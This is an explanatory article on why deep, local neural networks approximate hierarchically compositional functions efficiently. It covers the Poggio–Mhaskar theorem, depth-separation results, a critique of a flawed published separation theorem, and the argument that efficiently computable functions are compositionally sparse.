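# Hierarchical Compositional Structure in Deep Learning: Why Depth and Locality Help on Data Built from Sub-Features

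## Functions and data built from parts: the terms needed

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. One explanation for why it works well on images and text is that a picture or a sentence has parts, those parts have smaller parts, and a network with many layers can process them level by level. Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-authors have been turning this explanation into theorems since 2015, and other groups have tested it on artificial data and real images.

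*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture that contains a face, a body and a background. The face has eyes, ears, a nose and a mouth, each of which is a combination of edges. Similarly, in text, letters form words and words form phrases. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) points out that the small features in such data mostly interact with their neighbours, while distant parts of the input tend to affect one another through the larger units that contain them.

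Trained networks show a similar progression. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) reviews experiments in which early layers respond to edges and later ones to shapes or whole objects. These results are suggestive, but they don't show how many images the network needed or whether a one-layer network would have done just as well. Answering these questions requires a precise definition of "built from parts".

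### A function with eight inputs

A task of this kind is a function: the pixels go in and the label comes out. Let d be the number of inputs. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, use an example with d = 8, which we can compute in three stages:

y1 = h11(x1, x2), y2 = h12(x3, x4), y3 = h13(x5, x6), y4 = h14(x7, x8)

z1 = h21(y1, y2), z2 = h22(y3, y4)

f(x1, …, x8) = h3(z1, z2)

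We can draw f as a tree with its eight inputs in a row at the bottom. Four functions above them, h11 to h14, each turn two neighbouring inputs into one number. On the next level, h21 combines the outputs of h11 and h12, and h22 combines those of h13 and h14. At the top, h3 combines these two numbers into the value of f. These seven functions are the tree's nodes, and they form three levels. A binary tree of this shape with d inputs has d − 1 nodes and log2 d levels.

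The small functions h are called constituent functions. A function is hierarchically local compositional if it can be computed in stages like this, with each stage combining only a few outputs of the stage before. The number of inputs per part is s (here 2) and the number of levels is L (here 3). Poggio and his co-authors also use a broader term, compositional sparsity, for functions composed of constituent functions that each have a bounded number of inputs, provided that the number of constituent functions grows only polynomially with d. This broader term doesn't require the parts to be neighbours or the graph to be a tree.

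The restriction to a tree is severe, because x1 and x2 can affect the output only through the single number that h11 returns. Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and every constituent function returns 0 or 1. A function of eight such inputs is a table with 256 entries, so there are 2^256 possible functions. Each of the tree's seven nodes is one of the 16 functions of two bits, so the tree can represent at most 16^7 = 2^28 of the 2^256 functions.

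### Networks, patches and shared weights

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, today usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Depth is the number of hidden layers, which are those between the input and the output, and width is the number of units in a hidden layer. A shallow network has one hidden layer. With enough units, even a shallow network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so the argument for depth has to be that it reduces the resources needed, such as units or training examples.

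In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. With locality, each unit receives only a small group of adjacent inputs, called a patch. Weight sharing is a separate property, in which the units at every position in a layer use the same weights, so a pattern learned in one corner of an image can be recognized in another. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, have both. Many also use pooling, which replaces the outputs at neighbouring positions with their average or maximum, so the exact position of a pattern matters less.

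Locality and weight sharing are separate properties, as the eight-input tree shows. The tree is local because each h has only two inputs. Weight sharing would also require h11, h12, h13 and h14 to be the same function, and h21 and h22 to be the same function as each other. Poggio and colleagues do not require this. They attribute the exponential advantage of deep networks to locality at each level of the hierarchy, although people often credit convolutional networks' success to weight sharing.

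### The curse of dimensionality

Learning a function by measuring it on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 on each axis requires 10 points for one input variable, 100 for two, and 10^8 for eight. With spacing ε and d input variables, the number is (1/ε)^d. The curse of dimensionality is this exponential growth, as d increases, in the number of examples or network parameters needed for a given accuracy.

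Choosing the points more cleverly does not remove this problem. Among P random training examples in d dimensions, the typical distance from one example to its nearest neighbor shrinks only as P^(−1/d). If we know only that f does not change too abruptly, the test error (the error on new inputs) falls no faster than that distance. Halving the error in eight dimensions then requires 2^8 = 256 times as many examples, and for an image with a thousand pixels the factor is 2^1000.

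In the tree, each constituent function has two inputs, so 100 grid points describe it, and all seven functions take 700 points instead of 100 million. This reduction makes the hierarchical assumption attractive. The count is a little optimistic, though, because it assumes that intermediate values such as h11 and h21 can be measured separately. The training data contain only x1 to x8 and the final value of f.

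### Three questions

That gap is the reason to keep three questions separate. Approximation concerns how large a network must be to represent f to a given accuracy, whether or not training finds that network. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given test error. Training concerns whether gradient descent finds a good network. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the error on the examples.

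A larger tree shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose f has 64 inputs, each 0 or 1, and its constituent functions also return 0 or 1. Approximation is easy, since 63 small nodes represent f exactly. For sample complexity, suppose the learner knows the shape of the tree and has unlimited time. There are at most 16^63 = 2^252 candidate functions. A candidate that is wrong on more than a tenth of all inputs has a probability below 0.9^1800 of agreeing with 1,800 random examples. The chance that any such candidate agrees with all the examples is therefore below 2^252 × 0.9^1800, which is less than one in a million. So 1,800 examples, out of 2^64 possible inputs, are enough for 90% accuracy.

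But no computer can check 2^252 candidates one by one. Gradient descent instead follows a slope, and the number of candidates does not ensure that the slope leads towards the right function. Favero states that efficient representation does not guarantee that gradient descent can learn a hierarchical task. Petrini cites work that identifies a further condition, that features of the input must correlate with the label. Without such correlations, gradient descent has little to follow, however small the ideal network is.

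Successful training does not settle the other questions either. Large networks can fit random labels perfectly, so a perfect score on the training examples is not evidence that a network will do well on new inputs. Nor does the number of parameters determine how many training examples are needed, because networks with far more parameters than examples often predict new cases well, contrary to classical statistical theory.

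Poggio and colleagues made much the same division in 2017 and dealt mainly with approximation. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say the field moved through these topics in order, from what models can express, to when learning from finite samples generalises, to the dynamics of training. A lot of confusion about whether theory "explains" deep learning comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

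### Fixed features and learned features

Much of the theory of training relies on a comparison with kernel methods, which are older and far easier to analyse. A kernel k(x, x′) is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. Given training examples x^(1), …, x^(P), a kernel method predicts

f(x) = a_1 k(x^(1), x) + … + a_P k(x^(P), x)

and adjusts only the coefficients a_1, …, a_P. The measure of similarity never changes, so the choice of kernel decides in advance which features of the data count.

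A very wide network can behave in the same way. With the usual scaling of the weights, tiny changes to a huge number of them together change the output by a useful amount. The weights therefore stay close to their random initial values, and training only recombines the features that the hidden layers had at initialization. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy regime. In the feature learning regime, the hidden layers change to represent structure in the data. For a network with one hidden layer of width H, dividing the output by a further factor of √H is enough to switch from the kernel regime to feature learning, because the output then starts close to zero and the weights have to change a lot to fit the labels.

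Researchers can train the same architecture in either the lazy (kernel) regime or the feature-learning regime. If it performs as well in the lazy regime, the architecture alone explains the performance. According to Petrini, fully connected networks tend to do better on image tasks in the lazy regime, whereas convolutional networks generally gain from feature learning.

### Other assumptions that make learning easier

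Hierarchy is one candidate for the structure that lets networks escape the curse of dimensionality, and smoothness is the classical one. If a function f of d variables has r derivatives, the error after P training examples falls roughly as P^(−r/d), which helps only when r is comparable to d. With a thousand pixels and two derivatives, halving the error takes 2^500 times as many examples. Smoothness could explain learning from images only if the function from pixels to labels had hundreds of derivatives, and there is no reason to believe it does.

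The images that actually occur may lie on a data manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension inside the space of all possible images. The dimension of that surface then replaces d, but it is still large. For ImageNet, a standard collection of about 10^7 labelled photographs, it is estimated at around 50, and Cagnetta and colleagues note that covering a space of that dimension would take on the order of e^50 examples, which is more than 10^20. Petrini warns that such estimates assume a smooth surface and may well be too low. Low dimension and smoothness of the target function also can't explain why deep networks often do much better than ordinary kernel methods on real data, because kernel methods that depend only on the distance between two inputs can already exploit both properties.

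Another assumption is that f depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, called projections. Then f(x) = g(Ax), where the matrix A reduces the d inputs to a few numbers. For example, the corner pixels of a photograph might be irrelevant to f. Feature learning helps here because a network can learn the relevant directions, while a fixed kernel cannot. But one hidden layer is enough for this, so the assumption doesn't explain why depth helps.

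The closest alternative is a sum of local terms, in which f adds up one contribution from each patch. In the eight-input case this would be h11(x1, x2) + h12(x3, x4) + h13(x5, x6) + h14(x7, x8). Convolutional networks can learn such functions, even in the kernel regime, from a number of examples that depends on the patch size and hardly on d. But a sum leaves out interactions between distant inputs. Changing x1 has the same effect on the total whatever x8 is, whereas in the tree h3 can make the effect of x1 depend on x8. For example, two eyes are much stronger evidence of a face when there is a mouth below them, and a sum cannot express that unless a single patch covers both the eyes and the mouth.

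The hierarchical assumption keeps the constituent functions small while letting every input interact with every other. It does not require the rival assumptions of smoothness, low dimension or few projections. Cagnetta and colleagues built a synthetic grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, that can violate all three at once, and deep networks still learn it from a number of examples polynomial in d. The assumptions can also be combined, as in Poggio and Mhaskar's network-size theorem, which assumes the constituent functions are smooth.

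### Before 2015

Engineers built hierarchical networks long before anyone could explain why the hierarchy helped. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network that alternates two kinds of layer. In the first kind, each "S-cell" responds to a particular feature in a small area of the previous layer, and groups of S-cells have identical connections at shifted positions. In the second, a "C-cell" responds strongly if at least one S-cell in its area does. The part of the image that affects a cell grows from layer to layer, until the whole image affects each cell in the last layer. The network therefore combined locality, weight sharing, pooling and depth. Fukushima repeatedly showed it a set of patterns without labels, after which each pattern activated a single C-cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared in the image.

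Fukushima took this design from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the visual cortex, in which simple cells feed complex cells and these feed higher-level cells. He acknowledged that some experimental data contradicted their original account. HMAX, a 1999 model of cortical object recognition that Poggio worked on, also derives from that account. *Top-Down Feedback in an HMAX-Like Cortical Model of Object Perception* groups HMAX with the Neocognitron and Yann LeCun's convolutional networks because all of them alternate template matching with pooling.

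Theory was slow to explain why depth helps. Poggio and colleagues recall that work in the 1980s concentrated on networks with one hidden layer, mainly because deeper ones performed no better in practice then. A 1999 review by Allan Pinkus only conjectured that two hidden layers might be significantly more promising than one. In 2003 Poggio and the mathematician Steve Smale wrote that the kind of learning theory they had outlined "does not offer any general argument in favor of hierarchical learning machines". They found this puzzling because the visual cortex is strongly hierarchical and hierarchical systems were already doing better in several engineering applications.

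## Poggio and Mhaskar's theorem: why a matching deep network needs fewer units

Covering the eight-input tree with a separate grid for each node takes 700 points instead of 100 million, because each node has only two inputs. Poggio and Hrushikesh Mhaskar, a mathematician who works on approximation theory, turned this kind of count into a theorem about network size. The theorem is only about approximation, not sample complexity or training.

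### The two bounds

Let f be a function of d inputs, each between −1 and 1, with r continuous derivatives of bounded size. The goal is a network whose output differs from f by at most ε at every input. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this with a number of units on the order of

ε^(−d/r).

Now suppose that f is also a binary tree whose constituent functions each have r such derivatives. Give each node of the tree its own small group of units, connected only to that node's two inputs. Poggio and colleagues prove that this deep network needs a number of units on the order of

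(d − 1) ε^(−2/r).

The number of inputs appears in the exponent for the shallow network but only as a factor in front for the deep one. For an error of ε = 0.1 and r = 2 derivatives, ignoring constants, the shallow network needs 10,000 units with 8 inputs and the deep one needs 70. With 32 inputs, they need 10^16 and 310. Each additional input multiplies the shallow count by about 3.2 and adds 10 to the deep count.

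The exponent d/r comes from polynomials. A polynomial of degree q in d variables can match a function with r derivatives to within about q^(−r), and it has about q^d coefficients. An error of ε therefore takes a degree of about ε^(−1/r), and so about ε^(−d/r) coefficients. Mhaskar showed in 1996 that a shallow network can reproduce such polynomials as closely as one likes, with a number of units proportional to q^d. Squaring a number shows how. If σ is the nonlinear function in each unit and t is a very small number, then

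x² ≈ [σ(b + tx) − 2σ(b) + σ(b − tx)] / (t² σ″(b)),

so three units are enough. Other powers and products work similarly, with more terms. The method requires σ to be infinitely differentiable and not itself a polynomial. The ReLU, today's standard unit, which replaces negative values with zero, has a corner and fails the first condition. For ReLUs, Poggio and colleagues derive a similar pair of bounds for functions with a limited slope, with ε^(−d) for the shallow network and (d − 1)ε^(−2) for the deep one.

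### Proof of the deep bound

The first step is to approximate each constituent function separately. Each has two inputs and r derivatives, so the shallow bound applies with d = 2, and about ε^(−2/r) units reduce the error at that node to ε.

The second step tracks how errors pass up the tree. Let h be a node that receives the outputs of h1 and h2, and let P, P1 and P2 be the networks that approximate h, h1 and h2. In *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, Mhaskar and Poggio (2016) split the combined error into two parts using the intermediate value h(P1, P2), which is the output of the true function h on the approximate inputs from P1 and P2.

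The network's output differs from this intermediate value only by the error of P, which is at most ε. The intermediate value differs from the correct output only because the inputs to h are slightly wrong. The proof bounds this second difference using the Lipschitz continuity of h, which means that h has a limited slope. If the slopes of h in its two inputs add up to at most M, and each input is wrong by at most δ, then the output changes by at most Mδ. The total error is therefore at most Mδ + ε.

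The third step is to count. There are d − 1 nodes with about ε^(−2/r) units each, which gives the bound.

The formula leaves out how much the errors grow on the way up. The nodes at the bottom receive exact inputs and have an error of ε. One level higher the error is at most ε + Mε, and after L levels it is at most

ε (1 + M + M² + … + M^(L−1)).

To bring the error at the top back down to 0.1, every node has to be more accurate and so needs more units. The table shows the result for r = 2.

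| Slope limit M | Error at the top, d = 8 | Units needed, d = 8 | Error at the top, d = 32 | Units needed, d = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3ε | 210 | 5ε | 1,550 |
| 2 | 7ε | 490 | 31ε | 9,610 |
| 4 | 21ε | 1,470 | 341ε | 105,710 |

The formal version of the theorem limits the derivatives tightly enough to keep M at most 1, so the first row applies. For larger M, the error grows exponentially with the number of levels. But a balanced binary tree has only log2 d levels, so the growth is polynomial in d, and the deep network still needs far fewer than 10^16 units. A chain, in which each node combines one new input with the result so far, has d − 1 levels. With slopes of 2, the error can grow by a factor of nearly 2^(d−1), and the number of units needed is again exponential in d. *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems* (2020) studies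 the same growth in general graphs, with a separate slope limit for each node.

The proof also depends on measuring the error by its maximum, whereas machine learning usually averages the squared error over the inputs that occur. An average can miss errors here because P receives the outputs of P1 and P2, not those of h1 and h2. Suppose h1 always outputs 0.5 and P1 always outputs 0.501. An average over the true intermediate values measures P's error only at 0.5, so P could be badly wrong at 0.501. A bound on the maximum error rules this out. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, conclude that there is no natural way to average here, because the true nodes and their approximations receive differently distributed inputs.

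### Locality and weight sharing

The proof does not require any two nodes to compute the same function, so the exponential advantage does not depend on weight sharing. If all nodes on a level do compute the same function, the network can use one set of weights per level. With 32 inputs, this reduces the number of sets from 31 to 5, which is useful but only a factor of about six. Locality reduces the exponent from 32/r to 2/r. Weight sharing without locality would leave each unit connected to all 32 inputs, and the exponent would stay at 32/r. Poggio and colleagues also found that convolutional networks with and without weight sharing did about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

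However, each constituent function must have very few inputs. The theorem extends from two inputs per node to s inputs, with ε^(−s/r) units per node. A convolutional network with 3 × 3 patches has s = 9, even with one number per pixel. At ε = 0.1 and r = 2, a single node then needs about 32,000 units. This number doesn't grow with the size of the image, but the constituent functions would have to be much smoother for the unit count to be practical.

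### General graphs and effective dimension

The structure does not have to be a tree. Poggio and colleagues extend the theorem to any directed acyclic graph, a diagram of nodes and arrows without loops, in which one node's output may go to several later nodes. If node v has d_v inputs and its function has r_v derivatives, the deep network needs on the order of

Σ_v ε^(−d_v/r_v)

units, where the sum runs over all nodes. They call d_v/r_v the effective dimension of the node. More generally, a class of functions has effective dimension D if ε^(−D) parameters are enough to approximate any function in it to within ε. For all functions of d inputs with r derivatives, D is d/r. For binary trees it is 2/r. A node with nine inputs and nine derivatives has the same effective dimension as one with two inputs and two derivatives, so smoothness can make up for a lack of locality.

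Their example |x² − y²| shows a different kind of saving, in which composition confines the rough part of a function to a single variable. The function has bounded slope but a sharp crease, so as a generic function of two inputs it has effective dimension 2 and takes about ε^(−2) parameters. We can also compute it in two stages, first x² − y² and then the absolute value. The first stage is a polynomial, which a fixed number of smooth units can approximate to any accuracy. The second has a corner but only one input, so it takes about ε^(−1) parameters. At ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of parameters from about 10,000 to about 100.

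Composition does not always help. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio, in *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better than Shallow Ones?*, point out that a composition of fairly simple functions can be more complicated than the function it computes, in which case the shallow network is the more efficient one. Mhaskar and Poggio's 2019 paper has an extreme case:

(x + 1) cosh( log( (2 + √(3 − 2x − x²)) / (x + 1) ) )

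For every x between 0 and 1, this expression equals 2. Poggio and Mhaskar conclude that it is meaningless to ask whether a given function is compositional, since the same function has many descriptions. The theorem requires only that at least one description has nodes of low effective dimension.

The network's graph only has to contain the function's graph, not match it exactly, because the weights on unneeded connections can be zero. A fully connected network with enough layers and units therefore also contains the tree. Poggio and colleagues note that all of the larger network's parameters must then be set, not just those of the smaller ideal one. So a designer who knows roughly how the inputs combine can build a somewhat larger network and still avoid exponential size. However, training may not find the right weights to set to zero.

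### What the shallow bound covers

The deep bound shows that a network of a certain size exists. To establish an advantage, we also need to know that shallow networks cannot do as well. Poggio and colleagues describe ε^(−d/r) as the best possible, based on a 1989 theorem by Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli. It covers every method that encodes a function as n numbers and reconstructs it from them, as long as the numbers change continuously with the function. For any such method, the error is at least about n^(−r/d) on some function with r derivatives.

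Deep networks are also methods of this kind. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, stresses that no choice of network avoids the curse of dimensionality if smoothness is all we know about f. Avoiding it requires a different class of functions or an additional assumption such as compositional structure.

Mhaskar and Poggio's 2019 paper shows how much the continuity condition matters, using the example of a binary tree with 1,024 inputs, for ReLU networks and a special class of smooth functions. If the weights have to depend continuously on f, the error falls as N^(−1) in a deep network with N units per node, and as N^(−1/512) in a shallow network with N units. Halving the error then takes twice as many units in the deep network and 2^512 times as many in the shallow one. Without the condition, the rates are about N^(−1.25) and N^(−0.5015), so halving the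 error takes about 1.7 times as many units in the deep network and 4 times as many in the shallow one. Depth still helps, but the gap is no longer exponential. Mhaskar and Poggio defend the condition by equating it with training a network on samples of f.

Poggio, Anselmi and Rosasco (2015), in *I-theory on depth vs width*, cite a theorem about networks with two hidden layers and a specially constructed, very complicated nonlinear function. Such a network can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy ε, with a number of units that depends on d but not on ε. They conclude that the number of units is not a good measure of complexity.

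Shallow networks also have good bounds in any dimension for some large classes of functions. Andrew Barron proved that if the high frequencies in f are weak enough, a shallow network with N units can reach an average error on the order of 1/√N, whatever d is. According to the 2025 survey, it is misleading to say that such results overcome the curse. They show that good weights exist, but not what information about f is needed to choose them.

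The lower bound concerns the worst function among all smooth functions, which may not be a tree. Poggio and colleagues argue that a shallow network can't represent the tree structure. That explains why its general guarantee is no better for trees than for other smooth functions, but it doesn't prove that shallow networks do badly on trees. They clearly do well on some, such as a sum of local terms, one for each of the four pairs of inputs, which is a tree whose upper nodes only add. A single hidden layer can give each term its own group of units, using about 40 units in all for ε = 0.1 and r = 2 if we again ignore constants.

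Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016) acknowledged in *Learning Functions* that the lower bound implies only that some hard function exists, and that this function could be "unreasonably pathological". They could rule this out for networks of Gaussian units, which respond to the distance between the input and a centre, but not for the networks in the theorem. For those, they proved only that a small deep network is guaranteed if f is known to be a tree, while no small network of any kind is guaranteed if f is known only to be smooth.

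### Addition, multiplication and parity

Showing that depth is necessary requires finding functions that small deep networks can represent but small shallow ones cannot. Addition is not such a function, even though it is a tree function, because each unit already sums its weighted inputs. One layer can therefore add a thousand numbers as easily as it can add two.

Multiplication is different. The product xy equals one quarter of (x + y)² − (x − y)², and the formula for squaring turns this into four units:

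σ(b + t(x + y)) + σ(b − t(x + y)) − σ(b + t(x − y)) − σ(b − t(x − y)) ≈ 4t² σ″(b) xy

A binary tree of such groups multiplies d numbers with 4(d − 1) units. The same method in one hidden layer takes a unit for every way of putting plus and minus signs in front of the d inputs, or 2^d units. For 8 inputs, the tree needs 28 units and the single layer needs 256. For 32 inputs, the tree needs 124 and the single layer more than 4 billion. In the journal version of their review, *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) cite a proof, sketched by Lin and Tegmark, that a shallow network of smoothed ReLUs needs on the order of 2^d units to come arbitrarily close to the product. The review calls multiplication the prototypical compositional function. A general polynomial is a sum of products, and depth alone doesn't prevent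 exponential growth in units if the number of products is itself exponential.

Their second argument for this claim does not work. If every input is −1 or 1, the product of the inputs gives their parity, that is, whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Johan Håstad proved that logic circuits of small fixed depth need exponentially many gates to compute parity, and Poggio and colleagues infer that shallow neural networks also need exponentially many units. But a neural unit can add up all its inputs, which an AND or OR gate cannot do. Parity depends only on the sum of the d inputs, which has d + 1 possible values. A zigzag line through the d + 1 corresponding points gives the correct parity for every input, and one hidden layer of d ReLUs can compute it. So parity does not separate deep from shallow networks, although the product over the whole range from −1 to 1 still may.

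### Other separations between deep and shallow networks

Matus Telgarsky's separation uses a zigzag too, but with exponentially many teeth. The tent map rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Two ReLUs compute it. Applying it to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so 20 layers with two units each produce a zigzag with 2^20 straight pieces, about a million. A single hidden layer of N ReLUs produces at most N + 1 pieces, so matching this 40-unit network takes about a million units. With far fewer units, the shallow network's long straight pieces miss most of the teeth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the theorem with a lower bound of 1/32 on such a network's average error.

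Telgarsky's result proves that a deep network can need exponentially fewer units than a shallow one. But his function has only one input, so it involves neither the curse of dimensionality nor local parts. Its slopes of about a million also put it far outside the class of functions in Poggio and Mhaskar's theorem. Mhaskar and Poggio object in their 2019 paper that such results show that hard functions exist but don't address the compositional structure of the function being approximated.

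Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a separation that does depend on the number of inputs, d. Their function depends only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can sum the squares of the inputs in the first layer and apply a function of one variable to the total in the second. With one hidden layer, each unit's output varies in only one direction, and the number of units needed grows exponentially with d. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019) lists related results for functions as simple as the indicator of a ball, which is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside.

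According to *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024), all earlier separations of this kind let either the required accuracy or the steepness of the function increase with d, so it was unclear whether the dimension itself caused the difficulty. When both are held fixed, a network with one hidden layer can approximate functions of the distance from the origin without growing exponentially with d. The 2024 paper constructs another function, with a fixed slope limit and on a region of fixed size, that separates one hidden layer from two. No network with one hidden layer gets its error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights grow exponentially with d.

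These results each concern particular hard functions. In 2015, Nadav Cohen, Or Sharir and Amnon Shashua proved a broader result for networks that multiply instead of applying ReLUs. If each of the d inputs has v possible values, a function can be written as a table with v^d entries, called a tensor. A shallow network of this kind represents the table as a sum of N terms, each a product of d functions, one per input. A deep network builds the table up in pairs, following the binary tree, which is called a hierarchical Tucker decomposition.

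A simple function shows the difference. Let f be 1 if x1 = x2, x3 = x4 and so on through all the pairs, and 0 otherwise. The tree checks each pair and multiplies the results. The values of f form a square table, with a row for each setting of the odd-numbered inputs and a column for each setting of the even-numbered ones. The 1s are exactly on the diagonal, so the rows are linearly independent and the table has rank v^(d/2). Each term of the shallow network contributes a table of rank 1, so the network needs at least v^(d/2) terms. With ten values per input, that is 10^4 terms for 8 inputs and 10^16 for 32.

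The same argument covers nearly all the functions in the class. A table has a lower rank only if the weights satisfy certain polynomial equations. Since one setting of the weights gives the high rank, almost every setting does. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua concluded that almost all functions computed by a polynomial-size deep network of this type require a shallow network of exponential size. This is much closer to what Poggio and Mhaskar need, but it applies to a different kind of network. Poggio and colleagues also complain that the tensor work does not identify which functions have such decompositions, and they think their own theorems do.

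### Theorem 5 of the 2017 review

Poggio and colleagues also tried to prove a separation between shallow and deep networks, but the two published versions of their review differ. Theorem 5 concerns functions of the form f2(f1(x1, …, xd)), where f1 takes all d inputs and f2 takes one, with bounds on their derivatives up to fourth order. In the February 2017 memo, the worst-case error with N units is at least about 2^(−N/(d−1)) for shallow networks and at most about N^(−4/d) for deep ones.

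These bounds do not prove that deep networks are more accurate than shallow ones. That would require the lower bound on the shallow error to be above the upper bound on the deep error, but it is below it and shrinks much faster. With d = 8 and N = 100, again ignoring constants, the shallow error is at least 0.00005 and the deep error is at most 0.1. Both bounds could hold even if shallow networks were two thousand times more accurate.

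The journal version replaces the error bound for shallow networks with a constant, so that the worst-case error never falls below a certain level, however many units the network has. This contradicts Theorem 1 of the same paper. The bound for deep networks requires the lower derivatives of f2 to be bounded, since otherwise f2 could magnify any error in f1 without limit. With those derivatives bounded, f2(f1(x)) is a function of d inputs with four bounded derivatives. Theorem 1 then gives shallow networks an error on the order of N^(−4/d), the same as for deep ones.

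The mistake is in the choice of the hard function. The proof uses a bump of width 4^(−N), which narrows as the network grows, and relies on the claim that every such bump belongs to the class. But the derivatives of a bump that narrow are too large for the class. The example would fail even with a better proof, because f1 takes all d inputs at once. The deep network therefore has no small parts to approximate separately, and its effective dimension is d/4, the same as the shallow network's.

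## Poggio and Fraser's argument that practical tasks are compositional

Poggio and Mhaskar proved that a deep network can be small if the task is a composition of small functions. Their theorem gives no reason to expect that recognizing a dog or predicting the next word is such a task. Poggio and his co-authors have looked for a reason in vision, physics, the wiring of the brain and, since 2022, the theory of computation.

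### Physics and the cortex

In a 2015 memo, Poggio and colleagues argued that some visual tasks are compositional by nature. Their example was recognizing an object at any position in a cluttered scene, which they argued shallow networks cannot do. But one such task is little evidence that others are compositional, and by 2017 they wanted a general explanation.

Many natural processes take place at a series of scales, and at each scale the parts interact mainly with their neighbours. Poggio and colleagues found this physical explanation of why practical tasks are compositional unsatisfactory. They pointed out that compositional structure has to belong to the function rather than its input, since the same photograph can be the input to both compositional and non-compositional functions. They also cited the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell switches on or off according to the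 states of its neighbours. With the right starting pattern, this grid can carry out any computation, so local laws are compatible with any computable behaviour, although the grid may be very slow to produce it.

Poggio and colleagues preferred an explanation based on the brain. A neuron cannot connect to a whole image, so the cortex has to work in local stages. Animals survived with such a brain because it solved enough of the problems that mattered. The questions people ask about images, and the language they ask them in, reflect what this brain can do. Poggio and colleagues wrote that neither argument was rigorous yet. The cortex argument also does not easily explain why deep networks do well at tasks such as predicting the shape of a protein, which no brain evolved to do.

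Poggio (2025) returns to physics in *Sparse Compositionality*, a set of lecture slides, with a theorem about systems in which influence spreads at a limited speed. In T time steps, each point of such a system can depend only on points within a certain distance. The state after T steps is therefore a composition with T levels, in which each node has a bounded number of inputs. This makes it plausible that networks can predict how physical systems evolve. But recognizing an object means working back from an image to its cause, and a process that is easy to run forwards can be very hard to reverse, a fact that modern cryptography relies on.

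### From a computer program to a sparse network

Poggio (2023) argues in *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that any task a computer can do in a reasonable time is compositionally sparse. The argument is about computation and does not depend on facts about nature or the brain. Poggio and Fraser (2024) built their account of deep learning on this claim in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*. If they are right, assuming compositional sparsity excludes almost no task that a network could do, because a network cannot do a task that no computer can do in a reasonable time.

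A reasonable time here means that the number of steps a Turing machine takes grows only polynomially with d. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head writes and which way it moves.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) give a full proof for inputs and outputs made of bits in the ICML paper *Position*. They first turn the machine into a circuit. One way to do this is to write out the tape once for every time step, each copy below the last. The head moves at most one cell at a time, so the content of a cell depends only on the same cell and its two neighbours in the row above, and a fixed group of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it. A machine that runs for T steps uses at most about T cells, so about T²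 such groups reproduce the whole computation. Danhofer and colleagues cite a more careful construction that needs only about T log T gates. For d = 1,000 inputs and T = d² steps, that is roughly 20 million gates.

Next they limit the number of inputs per gate. A tree of k − 1 two-input gates can replace a gate with k inputs, so an AND of 12 bits becomes 11 two-input ANDs. This increases the size of the circuit by at most a polynomial factor. The resulting graph has no loops, polynomially many nodes, and at most two inputs per node, as compositional sparsity requires.

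The last step turns the circuit into a network. For inputs of 0 and 1,

AND(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1)

OR(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

NOT(x) = 1 − x

so each gate needs at most one ReLU. These formulas are exact, and no errors build up from level to level as they can in Poggio and Mhaskar's construction. Connecting the units in the same way as the gates gives a deep, sparse network of polynomial size.

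Poggio and colleagues considered a version of this idea in 2017, noting that every computable function is a composition of elementary steps but that this generic compositionality does not guarantee good approximation by deep networks. Poggio and Fraser's later argument adds a time limit, which makes the number of steps, and therefore the number of nodes, polynomial.

### Real-valued inputs

A stored photograph is already a string of bits, so the proof covers it. Functions of real numbers need a further condition. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed in 1957 that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build every continuous function. For d = 8 variables, their formula uses 17 outer functions and 136 inner ones. Without a further condition, every continuous function would be compositionally sparse and the thesis would be trivial. Poggio's memo requires smoothness, which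 excludes the formula because its inner functions are too rough for a network to approximate efficiently.

The smoothness condition has changed between versions. In January 2023, *Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio, 2023) required the first derivatives of f to have a limited slope. The March memo required this only of f itself. It also equated the smoothness of f with that of its constituent functions, but a smooth function can have constituents that aren't smooth. For example, cubing the cube root of x gives back x, but the cube root has an infinite slope at zero. This matters because Poggio and Mhaskar's theorem requires smooth constituent functions, and Poggio and Fraser combine it with the computability theorem to conclude that small networks exist. Replacing each gate directly with a ReLU avoids the problem.

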